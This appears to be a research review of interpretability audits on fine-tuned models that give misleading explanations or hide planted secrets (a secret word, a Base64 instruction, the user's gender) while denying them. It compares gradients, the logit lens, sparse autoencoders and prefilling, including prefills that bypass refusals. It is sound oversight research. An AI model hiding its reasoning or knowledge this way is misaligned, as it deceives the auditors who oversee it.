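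The second measure is whether the inferred rule includes the right fields. The resampling test described earlier counts a field as relevant if changing it alone changes the answer more than 1% of the time. In principle, a tree could check a field that makes no difference because both of its values lead to the same answer, and the test would exclude that field. Zhong and colleagues report that the test recovers the fields in the planted trees. Their released code stores the test results with the planted rule, so a method would get no credit for finding a field that a model had picked up by accident. A model could pick up such a field because it only had to match its rule in 95% of cases.

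They then searched GPT-5.1's rule for field names and common synonyms, and computed an F1 score from two quantities. Precision is the share of the named fields that are relevant, recall is the share of the relevant fields that are named, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the real rule uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and GPT-5.1 names only colour and drivetrain, precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%.

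### The elicitation confounder

Pando controls the models' explanations to guard against the elicitation confounder, the risk of crediting a white-box tool with information the model would have revealed if asked. Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much such a tool can add once the auditor has the examples and the explanation.

Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new prompt and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the given information. Then

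0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

In the formula, I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount that someone who already knows D, V and X learns about Y from W. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The difference can't be negative because a predictor can always ignore W. For the upper limit, let η be the probability that the answer is yes, given the predictor's information. The best predictor chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. Adding W to the predictor's information changes η, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of this change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average to at most the square root in the formula.

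If the examples and the explanation leave yes and no equally likely, and W shifts the odds to 55:45 either way, accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. W then carries about 0.005 nats, so the limit on the gain is √0.0025, or 5 points, which is almost exactly the actual gain. The limit is looser when W carries more information. If W settled the answer, it would carry 0.69 nats and the limit would be 59 points, but accuracy can rise by only 50. If the explanation already states the whole rule, W adds no information and no tool can help.

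All of this applies to ideal predictors, which GPT-5.1 is not. It can do worse with more information, since a long and mostly irrelevant tool output may distract it. It can also do better with a tool that adds no information, if the output makes a pattern already in the examples easier to find. A gain in the experiment, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't prove whether a tool revealed something the examples lacked.

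The experiment also differs from the formula because only the prefill condition includes the model's explanation. In the RelP condition, GPT-5.1 is given the RelP scores and the examples but not the explanation, so the measured gain from RelP is relative to the examples alone.

### Accuracy on new decisions

The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with 90% confidence intervals. Each column covers 240 models.

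| Information besides the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Prefill | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
| None | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |

The columns contain different models with different rules, so the useful comparisons are within a column. RelP beat the examples alone by 4.7, 6.4 and 3.7 points, and the ordinary gradient beat them by 2.6 to 2.9. The logit lens made practically no difference. Neither did sparse autoencoders, which reached 74.9%, 72.0% and 74.9%, or circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another and reached 73.3%, 70.7% and 75.5%. (Zhong and colleagues' project page shows accuracies about two points higher.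 That is what the same results would give if the ten labelled prompts counted as correct predictions.)

When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, prefilling was the best method and beat the examples alone by 8.8 points, but it was still wrong on almost a fifth of new decisions. One reason may be that the continuation stopped after ten tokens. "Oversight_level = Low, logging = Off" already takes about that many, so a three-field explanation would often lack its third condition. An explanation also covers only the path that one prompt takes through the tree.

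With misleading explanations, prefilling scored 1.9 points below the examples alone, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations had a clearer effect on which fields GPT-5.1 mentioned in its rules. Its rules mentioned the fields from the false explanation 21.8% of the time, against 15.2% expected by chance. With RelP the figures were 5.7% and 5.1%, not a reliable difference. GPT-5.1 could check the stated reasons against ten real answers, which probably kept it from being misled more often.

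An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether its explanations are true. In this experiment, RelP scored 2.4 points lower than prefilling when the explanations were true and 5.6 points higher when they were false, so it was the safer choice for someone with access to the weights.

### Naming the right fields

The differences are much larger when the question is which fields the rule uses. The table gives the average F1 in percent.

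| Information besides the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 78.4 ± 2.7 | 75.7 ± 3.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient | 73.6 ± 3.1 | 71.4 ± 3.4 | 73.7 ± 3.1 |
| Prefill | 65.7 ± 3.8 | 80.5 ± 2.9 | 56.2 ± 4.3 |
| Logit lens | 62.1 ± 4.0 | 60.4 ± 3.8 | 65.1 ± 3.8 |
| None | 61.6 ± 3.9 | 60.1 ± 3.9 | 64.2 ± 3.9 |

Without explanations, RelP raised F1 by 16.8 points and accuracy by 4.7 points. Precision rose from 69.0% to 89.6% and recall from 59.3% to 74.2%. This table matters more than the previous one to someone who wants to know whether a lender's model uses religion, because they are asking about that field and not trying to predict every decision.

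Precision was also higher than recall. For four-field rules, 81% of the fields that GPT-5.1 named with RelP's help were relevant, but it named only 46% of the relevant fields. So a field that GPT-5.1 names probably matters, but if it leaves a field out, that is weak evidence that the model being studied ignores that field.

### Larger rules and fewer examples

Results for the models without explanations depend heavily on the size of the rule:

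| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, examples only | F1, RelP | F1, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 34.0 |

One-field rules leave little room for improvement, since ten examples are usually enough to identify them. RelP's lead in accuracy is largest for rules with two and three fields, then shrinks as fields are added. Its lead in F1 grows to 23 points at three fields and stays there.

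Accuracy falls at four fields partly because ten examples are too few to determine the rule, even for an auditor who knows the fields. A tree of depth four contains 15 checks, each of which may have its own threshold, and 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six endpoints without an answer. Suppose an auditor knew all 15 checks exactly and only had to learn the answers from the examples. If all endpoints were equally common, a new prompt would reach one that the examples had covered about 48% of the time, and guessing the rest would give an accuracy of about 74%. The same calculation gives 87% for three fields and 97% for two. At depth four, a program that copied the answer of the most similar example reached 59.0%, only 1.8 points less than GPT-5.1 with RelP.

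Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 20 and 50 examples. With three examples, RelP scored about 10 points higher than the examples alone, both for models without explanations and for models with misleading ones. The gaps narrowed with more examples, but the methods stayed in the same order. The gain has limited practical value because an auditor who has a model's weights can usually run it thousands of times, and would rarely be restricted to three or ten random examples. RelP's advantage matters most where each answer is hard to obtain or where the prompt has far more than ten parts.

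### How much could be chance?

For models without explanations, the intervals for the ordinary gradient (75.7% to 80.1%) and for the examples alone (72.7% to 77.3%) overlap. If the two averages came from separate sets of models, the 90% interval for their difference would run from about −0.3 to 6.1 points, so the gradient's lead could be due to chance.

But both methods were tested on the same 240 models, with the same ten examples for each. One-field rules are easy and four-field rules are hard for both methods, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation. A rough calculation from the published averages at each depth gives a 90% interval of 0.7 to 5.1 points for the gradient's lead, assuming that depth is the only thing the two scores have in common. The interval would be narrower if particular rules or sets of examples were also easier for both methods, which seems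 likely. The gradient's lead is probably real, but it could be very small. The evidence for RelP is stronger, since in two of the three columns its interval doesn't overlap with that of the examples alone. For F1, neither RelP's interval nor the gradient's overlaps with that of the examples alone in any column.

The choice of which results to show can't easily explain the gradient's lead either. Zhong and colleagues tried 18 versions of the methods and reported the best of each type. Several of the 18 were sparse autoencoders, so those tools had more chances than the gradient to do well by luck.

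Results for a single model are much less reliable. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reran the protocol on 80 of the car models, repeating every test five times. For one model with a one-field rule, GPT-5.1 found the rule with RelP's help in all five runs. For another, whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower, the accuracies were 76%, 87%, 47%, 57% and 77%, even though the examples and RelP scores were the same each time. Three runs produced rules based mainly on interior and price, one produced a rule based only on fuel economy, and one produced a rule that gave a yes if an odd number of three conditions held. This variation averages out over 240 models, but an auditor usually has only one model and should run such a procedure several times.

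### Better inference from the same examples

GPT-5.1 doesn't make the best use of ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards every tree that disagrees with an example, and predicts new answers by a majority vote of the rest. The program counts a field as important if it appears in the surviving trees more often than average, and it never uses the model's explanations.

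| | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GPT-5.1 with examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Accuracy, tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Accuracy, GPT-5.1 with RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| F1, GPT-5.1 with examples only | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| F1, tree voting | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| F1, GPT-5.1 with RelP | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |

Tree voting closes about half of the accuracy gap between the examples alone and RelP in the first two columns, and nearly all of it in the third. Its accuracy also roughly matches that of the ordinary gradient. Better reasoning about the same examples can therefore produce a gain similar to a tool's, so a three-point gain over GPT-5.1 is weak evidence that a tool revealed anything new about a model. Tree voting closes only about 40% of the F1 gap in the first two columns and 57% in the third. The larger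 remaining gap is better evidence that RelP's scores contain information about the fields that is hard to get from ten answers.

The program has an unfair advantage because its design uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree with at most four fields. GPT-5.1's instructions mention neither trees nor a maximum size, and nobody would know this about an ordinary model. A fairer test of RelP would also use its scores in the voting program, for example by giving more votes to trees that use high-scoring fields.

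The README for Zhong and colleagues' code says that tree voting uses embedding gradients, but the paper describes a program that uses only the labelled examples, which it receives in random order. If the README were right about the published results, tree voting would not be a black-box baseline. The README entry is probably an error or refers to another version, because the paper's description is far more detailed and nothing in it requires gradients.

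### Other prompts and other training

The methods ranked similarly for all three decisions. Without explanations, RelP scored higher than the examples alone by 6.2 points for cars, 3.4 for films and 4.6 for policy violations.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on prompt format. For the car decision, they trained more models using the same format in training and testing, which they had not done in the main experiment. The format was either a fixed sentence or a list of fields. The table gives accuracies for models without explanations.

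| | Varied wording | Fixed sentence | List of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 80.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gradient | 76.8 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| Prefill | 75.8 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Logit lens | 74.2 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
| Examples only | 74.4 | 74.2 | 71.6 |

RelP or the ordinary gradient comes first in every column, but the size of the lead varies a lot. With the fixed sentence, the gradient was only half a point better than the examples alone. Each average covers 80 models, which in the main experiment gave an interval of about four points either side. The table therefore supports only the general pattern, and doesn't establish, for example, that RelP is better than the ordinary gradient in every format.

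To check for damage from narrow training, Zhong and colleagues mixed in general text, one part to four parts of car decisions, and tested rules with up to three fields:

| | No mixing | Instruction-following data | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 87.6 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Gradient | 82.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Logit lens | 80.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| Examples only | 80.3 | 83.0 | 78.4 |

RelP remained ahead. The logit lens was 4.4 points better than the examples alone when the mixture contained web text and slightly worse with the instruction-following data, but each average covers only 60 models.

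This check may not settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues found that mixing did not preserve the released models' general abilities. On a standard test of chat quality, the models without mixing scored 10–20% below the original Gemma model, depending on the size of the rule. The few mixed models they tested scored about 20% below it when mixed with instruction-following data and 37% below it when mixed with web text. So the mixed models may have been more disturbed than the others, at least in this respect.

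They then retrained 80 of the car models on the same rules with DPO, which teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This did less damage to the models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in four measures of the models' condition explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond the effect of the rule's size. The same changes explained only 1% of the variation in how much GPT-5.1 improved when given only the examples, so the pattern isn't just due to some rules becoming easier to guess. The result is correlational, and no single measure predicted the improvement reliably. It also doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the examples alone on undamaged models. But it does mean that Pando is weaker evidence against the logit lens in general than against using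 it on models trained like Pando's.

### An automated search for something better

Zhong and colleagues had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve these methods. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours for roughly $600, using only car models without explanations. It started from a combination of prefilling and ordinary gradients, then replaced the gradients with RelP. Later versions also listed simple rules that fitted the examples, such as a fuel-economy limit, and told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields and check its rule against every example.

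| | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, final version | F1, RelP | F1, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models, no explanations | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
| Other decisions, no explanations | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| Misleading explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

The gains in accuracy are well within the confidence intervals. Claude Code also tried and discarded more than 45 other variants, including ones based on the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, attention weights and probes. This makes it less likely that a small change in presentation would have made these sources useful, although a failed search by one agent doesn't show that they contain nothing useful.

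One of the changes it kept was a gradient-guided prefill. The program first computes the RelP scores. If the highest score is more than 1.5 times the second-highest, the program adds the top field's name to the prefill, so "yes, because" becomes "yes, because the price". This makes an empty continuation less likely, but the field named in the resulting "explanation" then comes from RelP and not from the model.

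In one published example, the model's rule depended only on fuel economy. For one approved car, however, price scored 9.0 and the next field 5.2, which was enough to trigger the longer prefill. The recorded explanation was "yes, because the price is $61,135", and GPT-5.1's prompt described this as the model's self-reported reasoning. For refused cars, fuel economy had by far the highest score and was the reason given in the explanations. In both cases, the explanation repeated RelP's answer, so it should not count as separate evidence for that answer.

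GPT-5.1 still named the right field because fuel economy had by far the highest average score over ten cars, 20.7 against 9.8 for horsepower. The rule it inferred, to approve cars that get 32 miles per gallon or less, predicted 97% of new decisions correctly. But for that approved car, fuel economy wasn't among the four highest scores. Averages over several prompts can therefore identify a global rule even when the scores for one decision point to the wrong field.

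In another example, the rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and RelP gave these fields the three highest average scores. But GPT-5.1 left out horsepower when it wrote a rule from the scores. Its rule predicted 75% of new decisions correctly. The instruction to start with one or two fields may have contributed to the omission.

Claude Code also proposed changing field values and running the model again. The researchers refused because the benchmark allows no new or modified prompts. Pando therefore compares gradients with passive sampling but not with counterfactual edits. With only ten labelled fields, such edits would take little compute, although a numerical field might need several edits to cross its threshold.

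## Why did gradients work where the logit lens failed?

Zhong and colleagues argue that most of the tools they tested show which fields are present in a prompt, while gradients show which fields affect the decision. A car model has to process the price even if its rule ignores it, so a tool that reports what the model represents will report the price either way. To test this explanation, they measured what each tool's scores depend on.

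### Splitting up the variance

The test needed one score per field from each tool. For RelP and the plain gradient, the score was the sum over the field's tokens, as before. For the logit lens, it was the average logit of the field's name, such as "condition". For sparse autoencoders, it was the summed activation of all features whose descriptions mention the field. The test covered the 80 car models trained without explanations and the five fields that have only two possible values: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. With ten prompts per model, this gave 4,000 scores for each tool.

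These scores vary, and the analysis asks how much of the variance three facts can explain. The first is which field the score belongs to, the second is the field's value (used or new, for example), and the third is whether the field is in the model's rule. If s is a score, s̄ the average of all scores and ŝ the prediction from the known facts, the explained share is

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

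The calculation adds one fact at a time and records how much R² rises.

Suppose a tool scores colour 1 when it is outside the rule and 9 when it is in the rule, and scores condition 3 and 11. The average score is 6, and the squared distances from it add up to 68. Predicting each score from its field's average, 5 for colour and 7 for condition, reduces that total by 4, so the field explains 6% of the variance. Whether the field is in the rule explains the other 94%. If a second tool scores colour 1 and 2, and condition 9 and 10, the field explains 98% of the variance and the rule explains 2%. Both tools score each field higher when it is in the rule, but an auditor who ranks fields by the second tool's scores will always put condition first, even when only colour is in the rule.

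The table shows the actual shares. The last column is what remains after all three facts.

| Tool | Which field | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.392 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.737 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.507 |
| Autoencoder, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.870 |
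| Autoencoder, features unusual for the prompt | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.651 |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.994 |

Whether a field is in the rule explains more than half of the variance in RelP's scores and about 2% of the variance in the logit lens's scores, which depend mainly on the field's name. These shares can change with the order in which the factors enter the calculation, but the order should matter little here. The planted rules use randomly chosen fields, so a field's name is almost unrelated to whether the rule uses it.

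The plain gradient looks less impressive, since three quarters of its variance is unexplained. Some of that variance may be harmless. If all the gradients in one model are twice as large as those in another, the difference adds variance to the pooled scores but doesn't change the ranking of fields within either model.

The explanation fits the failures of the lens and of the autoencoder version that favours unusual features. In that version, an average of 110 features per prompt mentioned condition when the rule ignored it and 123 when the rule used it, while colour got no mentions in either case. The explanation fits less well for the version that ranks features by gradient, which has almost no bias toward particular fields and still fails. That version does measure influence on the decision, but its features have to be matched to fields through their descriptions, and the descriptions of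 its top features seldom mentioned any field of the car. On the BMW prompt, the highest-ranked feature in the first layer was about "code structure and related programming concepts". Gradients on the input don't need this matching step, because each score already belongs to a token.

### The same field in different models

A second analysis tested each of the ten fields separately. For condition, for example, it measured how well a tool's scores separate models whose rule uses condition from models whose rule doesn't. The measure is again AUROC (AUC for short), where 0.5 is chance. Every comparison is between scores for the same field, so favouring some fields over others doesn't lower a tool's AUC.

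RelP's AUC was at least 0.81 on every field and averaged 0.90. The plain gradient's was at least 0.79 and averaged 0.85. The logit lens averaged 0.50, no better than chance, so bias towards some fields was not its only problem.

The lens's average AUC covers a wide range across fields, from 0.22 for colour to 0.65 for horsepower. An AUC of 0.22 would be informative to an auditor who knew to reverse the score. Most of the range could be chance, because each field is in the rules of only about 20 of the 80 models. Counting the ten prompts from one model as a single observation gives a standard error of about 0.075, so every field except colour is within about two standard errors of 0.50.

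The cause of the result for colour is unclear. Zhong and colleagues attribute the result to a bias from the original training, but all 80 models started from the same original model, so such a bias should affect both groups equally. The average logit for colour is also slightly higher when the rule uses colour, which is the opposite of what the AUC suggests, although a few extreme scores could produce both results.

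### Different fields in the same model

An auditor with a single model can't compare its condition score with those of 79 other models. They have to decide whether condition matters more than price in this one, which is harder. Zhong and colleagues' average scores for fields outside and inside the rule give a rough check:

| Field | RelP, outside | RelP, inside | Gradient, outside | Gradient, inside | Lens, outside | Lens, inside |
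|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 3.0 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 41.9 | −9.9 | −9.5 |
| Year | 7.1 | 11.4 | 29.6 | 71.9 | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| Colour | 1.8 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 25.8 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Horsepower | 6.9 | 15.7 | 36.3 | 127.0 | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Drivetrain | 3.9 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 59.5 | −8.5 | −8.3 |
| Fuel economy | 3.4 | 18.1 | 20.1 | 175.9 | −10.2 | −9.9 |
| Seats | 2.7 | 7.7 | 13.7 | 54.8 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
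| Interior | 2.7 | 12.8 | 14.9 | 50.7 | −9.7 | −9.2 |
| Condition | 2.5 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 34.5 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| Price | 7.3 | 15.7 | 45.6 | 211.0 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

RelP gives condition an average of 9.0 when the rule uses it, and price an average of 7.3 when the rule ignores it. The field in the rule still scores higher, but by much less than you would expect from the AUC of 0.98 for condition. The plain gradient reverses the order, with condition averaging 34.5 when the rule uses it and price averaging 45.6 when the rule ignores it.

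A field inside the rule can be paired with a different field outside it in 90 ways. The field inside the rule has the higher average in all 90 pairs with RelP and in 84 with the plain gradient. With the logit lens, it has the higher average in 47 pairs and ties in one, where guessing would get about 45 right. These are averages over different models, so they don't show how often the order is wrong within a single model. Individual scores vary around the averages, so a field that leads another by 9.0 to 7.3 on average with RelP will sometimes score lower.

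Among fields outside the rule, RelP's average scores are highest for price, year and horsepower. These fields also have the longest numbers, so we would expect this result from adding up scores over tokens. The variance analysis excluded them because it covered only the five fields with two values. Its low figures for how much RelP and gradient scores depend on the field (0.034 and 0.053) therefore understate the bias an auditor would face with a full prompt.

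The bias is easy to correct when each field's usual score is known. Dividing the BMW's RelP scores by each field's average when it isn't part of the rule gives 3.1 for condition and 0.9 for price. Interior is second-highest, at 1.1, so condition's narrow lead in the raw scores becomes a clear one. But these averages come from dozens of models with known rules and the same prompt format, which the auditor of an ordinary model doesn't have. The model's scores before fine-tuning might serve as a substitute, but none of the tools in the benchmark used them this way.

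### Did the packaging decide the result?

Perhaps the logit lens failed because GPT-5.1, which had to infer the rule, received the lens's output in a much less useful form. With gradients, GPT-5.1 received a total for every field on every prompt, the averages over all ten prompts, and a note that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule. With the lens, it received raw word lists from the last position, with 13,000 entries over the ten prompts, and a summary of where the yes-or-no answer settled. Nothing in the published excerpt for the BMW points to the car's condition. The first layer's list begins with punctuation marks, and "yes" leads the lists for three later layers.

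There are two replies to this objection. First, the version of the lens that reported field-name logits also failed. On the car and film models without explanations, its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 73.7% for the word lists and 74.0% for the examples alone. Second, the variance and AUC analyses use the tools' scores directly, so GPT-5.1's difficulty in reading long lists can't have affected them.

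These replies show that the advantage of gradients goes beyond presentation, since their scores separate relevant from irrelevant fields before GPT-5.1 sees them. The replies are less conclusive about the logit lens, because both depend on the same way of turning its output into field scores. The commands in the code's README show that the variance analysis used the version with field names, so the figure of 0.468 describes the logits of words such as "brand" rather than the lists that GPT-5.1 received in the main experiment.

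The logit of a field's name is also an odd measure of whether the field matters. At the last position, the model is about to answer yes or no, and training rewards it for the right answer, not for making the word "condition" more likely there when condition is in the rule. The gradient starts from the difference between yes and no, so the two methods differed in what they measured as well as how they measured it.

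The team also used the standard logit lens without tuning it for the fine-tuned models, mainly to save resources and keep the comparison fair. Tuning would probably not have solved the problem. Fine-tuning changed only two sets of attention matrices and left the matrix that converts vectors to words unchanged, and decoding the answer at an earlier layer wouldn't reveal which field the answer depended on.

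Damage from narrow fine-tuning is another possible cause of the lens's failure. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car models by a gentler method and also studied 19 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any answer about the military. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But the lens can display the word "submarine", while a rule that outputs yes for used cars may not produce any word except "yes". Reducing the damage might therefore help the lens find topics without making it good at scoring fields.

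A third factor could also affect the correlation across the 19 quirky models, as it did with the original car models. GPT-5.1 was more accurate on car models with better general ability, even when it had only the ten examples and no tool. The models' ability can't have helped there, because GPT-5.1 saw only their yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to simpler rules, which are easier to guess and do less damage to a model's general ability when it learns them.

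### How far the results extend

Pando is unusually favourable to gradients because each field corresponds to a few known tokens. The score for a field such as condition is the sum of its tokens' scores. If a lending model's decision instead depended on how anxious an application letter sounded, the evidence could be spread across every sentence, and there would be no list of fields to rank. A rule could also depend on a combined quantity, such as price per seat, that doesn't appear in the prompt.

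All 720 models are versions of one model with about two billion parameters, and their rules check at most four fields. Many rules are simpler than that. Wang and colleagues looked for the single-field rule that best matched each of the 80 car models on its 100 test prompts:

| Fields in the planted tree | Average match of the best single-field rule | Models matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
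| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

One tree checked three fields but always gave the same answer as "yes if the car is used", because the other two checks made no difference. All nine methods in the comparison, including the one given only the examples, predicted that model's decisions perfectly. The averages for larger rules therefore include some easy cases, and interactions between several fields are rarer in the benchmark than the size of the trees suggests.

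The ban on editing prompts is another limitation, because changing condition and price one at a time could make the small differences between their scores unimportant.

Ziqian Zhong, the benchmark's lead author, says he trusts its negative results more than its positive ones because the setting is so clean. He expects the gains from gradients to be harder to reproduce in real audits, where the relevant features may not line up with tokens. His caution about the positive results seems right. The negative result for the logit lens is also narrower than it looks, because it concerns ranking visible fields, and a list of likely next words is not well suited to that task.

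## Does prefill do better on hidden facts and objectives?

Ranking the parts of a prompt can't reveal a fact or objective that the model learned in training if the prompt never mentions it. Suppose a model has learned that its user is a woman, and the user asks how much iron to eat each day. Gradient attribution could show that the word "iron" affected the reply, but no token states the user's gender, so an auditor needs a method that exposes what the model learned.

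The two largest comparisons covered here are *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Neither these papers nor the smaller comparisons described below list gradient attribution among the methods tested, so their results can show whether prefilling works better than the logit lens or plain questions, but not whether it works better than gradient attribution.

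### Three planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it.

| Secret | Original model | Examples that use the secret | Examples that hide it | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 | The word, in one try |
| An encoded instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 | The instruction, in five tries |
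| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 | Male or female, in one try |

The model with the secret word plays a guessing game in which it gives hints, for example that alchemists dreamed of making the substance from lead, but never uses the word "gold". The word appears in neither its prompt nor its training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The models whose secret is the user's gender learned from replies that suit only that gender. In one pair of training examples, the reply recommends 18 mg of iron a day for women and 8 mg for men. Both of these models also learned to refuse to answer "What is my gender?"

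Unlike the other two secrets, the encoded instruction appears in the prompt. It is written in Base64, a standard scheme that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. If the string encodes an instruction to write like a telegram, the model writes like a telegram but refuses to explain the string. Gradient attribution might show that the string affected the reply, but not what the string means. A human auditor could decode it with an ordinary tool, so uncovering this secret is less impressive than uncovering the other two.

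The auditor was a smaller language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it a prompt, the audited model's reply and the output of one tool. For the encoded instruction, they chose an auditor that can't read Base64. GPT-4 then rated how closely each of the auditor's five guesses matched the real instruction, and only the best rating counted, so the percentages for that secret are similarity ratings, not shares of correct guesses.

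### Prefill against the logit lens

The researchers used one set of prompts with ordinary requests, such as a question about posture at a desk, and another with direct demands for the secret.

Only white-box tools were tested on the ordinary requests. Words from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder usually helped the auditor do better than it did with the reply alone. The same kind of output from the model before fine-tuning didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, because Llama could already decode some Base64.

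On the direct demands, prefilling and user-persona sampling both scored above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The white-box tools also did better than the reply alone, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct demand without using the secret, so the secret is present in the activations for only some replies. Prefilling skips the refusal, which may be why it avoids this problem.

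A model made to complete a sentence about the user's gender will probably name a gender whether or not it has learned one. This can't be the main explanation for the results, because the researchers averaged them over models trained on female users and models trained on male users, so a prefill that always produced "female" would score 50%. An auditor with one suspicious model doesn't have its opposite for comparison, but can run the same prefill on the version before fine-tuning.

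### The choice of wording

The scores above 90% come from prefills that the researchers selected. They wrote ten openings for each secret, tried them on a separate set of prompts and kept the best. The table gives the range.

| Secret | Worst of ten openings | Average | Best of ten openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded instruction | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| User's gender | 44.6% | 58.9% | 88.0% |
| Secret word | 0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

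The wording of the prefilled opening made almost no difference for the encoded instruction, but it determined whether prefill was useful for finding the user's gender. All ten openings made much the same request, yet three scored 50% or less, which is no better than guessing. The best opening did well again on new prompts, so its success wasn't luck.

However, the researchers could identify the best opening only because they knew the user's gender. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no answers to check against. If they pick an opening at random, they can expect an accuracy of about 59% for gender, judging by the table. They could tune the wording on a planted model with a similar secret, but these results don't show that the best wording for one model is also the best for another.

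User-persona sampling was similarly sensitive to the surrounding text. The white-box tools also required an auditor to choose which layer and tokens to read, and the auditor might choose wrongly. For the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues read layer 23 at first-person pronouns such as "I", expecting the model to store information about the user there. For the secret word, they read layer 32 at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect would have less reason to look in those places.

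The conversation before a prefill can matter as much as its wording. In an earlier study of the guessing game, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models, each with a different secret word. They made ten attempts with each method:

| Method | Models whose word appeared at least once in ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
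|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill, with no conversation before it | 15% | 2% |
| Prefill, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

Three turns of play raised the prefill's success rate from 2% to 57.5%. The logit lens found the word for slightly more models than the prefill did when the auditor could consider the lens's top five words, but ten lists of five can contain 50 candidates, while ten prefills give at most ten.

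The last row is a reason to try ordinary sampling first. Another language model, without any special access, read the hints and guessed the word at least once for 19 of the 20 models. According to the study, this suggests that the task is easy, since a model concealing an objective would not normally offer clues to it.

### Why prefilling failed on the secret word

The white-box tools did best on only one of the three secrets, the secret word. When the "gold" model refused, for instance, the logit lens showed "gold", "golden" and the word for gold in several other languages, mixed with words of apology. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that prefilling failed because of how they had trained this particular model, so the result may not mean that finding a secret word requires looking inside the model.

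The way the prefill failed supports this explanation. After the prefill, the model rarely refused, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". When the researchers also asked for the hidden word in another language, the model gave it much more often. They suggest that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed one English token, while the concept and its translations remained available. If so, the prefill prevented most refusals but couldn't restore the suppressed token.

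Narrow training may also make the white-box tools look better than they are. A model trained on little besides one guessing game may keep the word active in its internal vectors whatever the question. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that simple tools can recover the subject of such training from a model's activations. The earlier study of 20 words also trained its models only on the game, so its logit lens figures may be inflated too.

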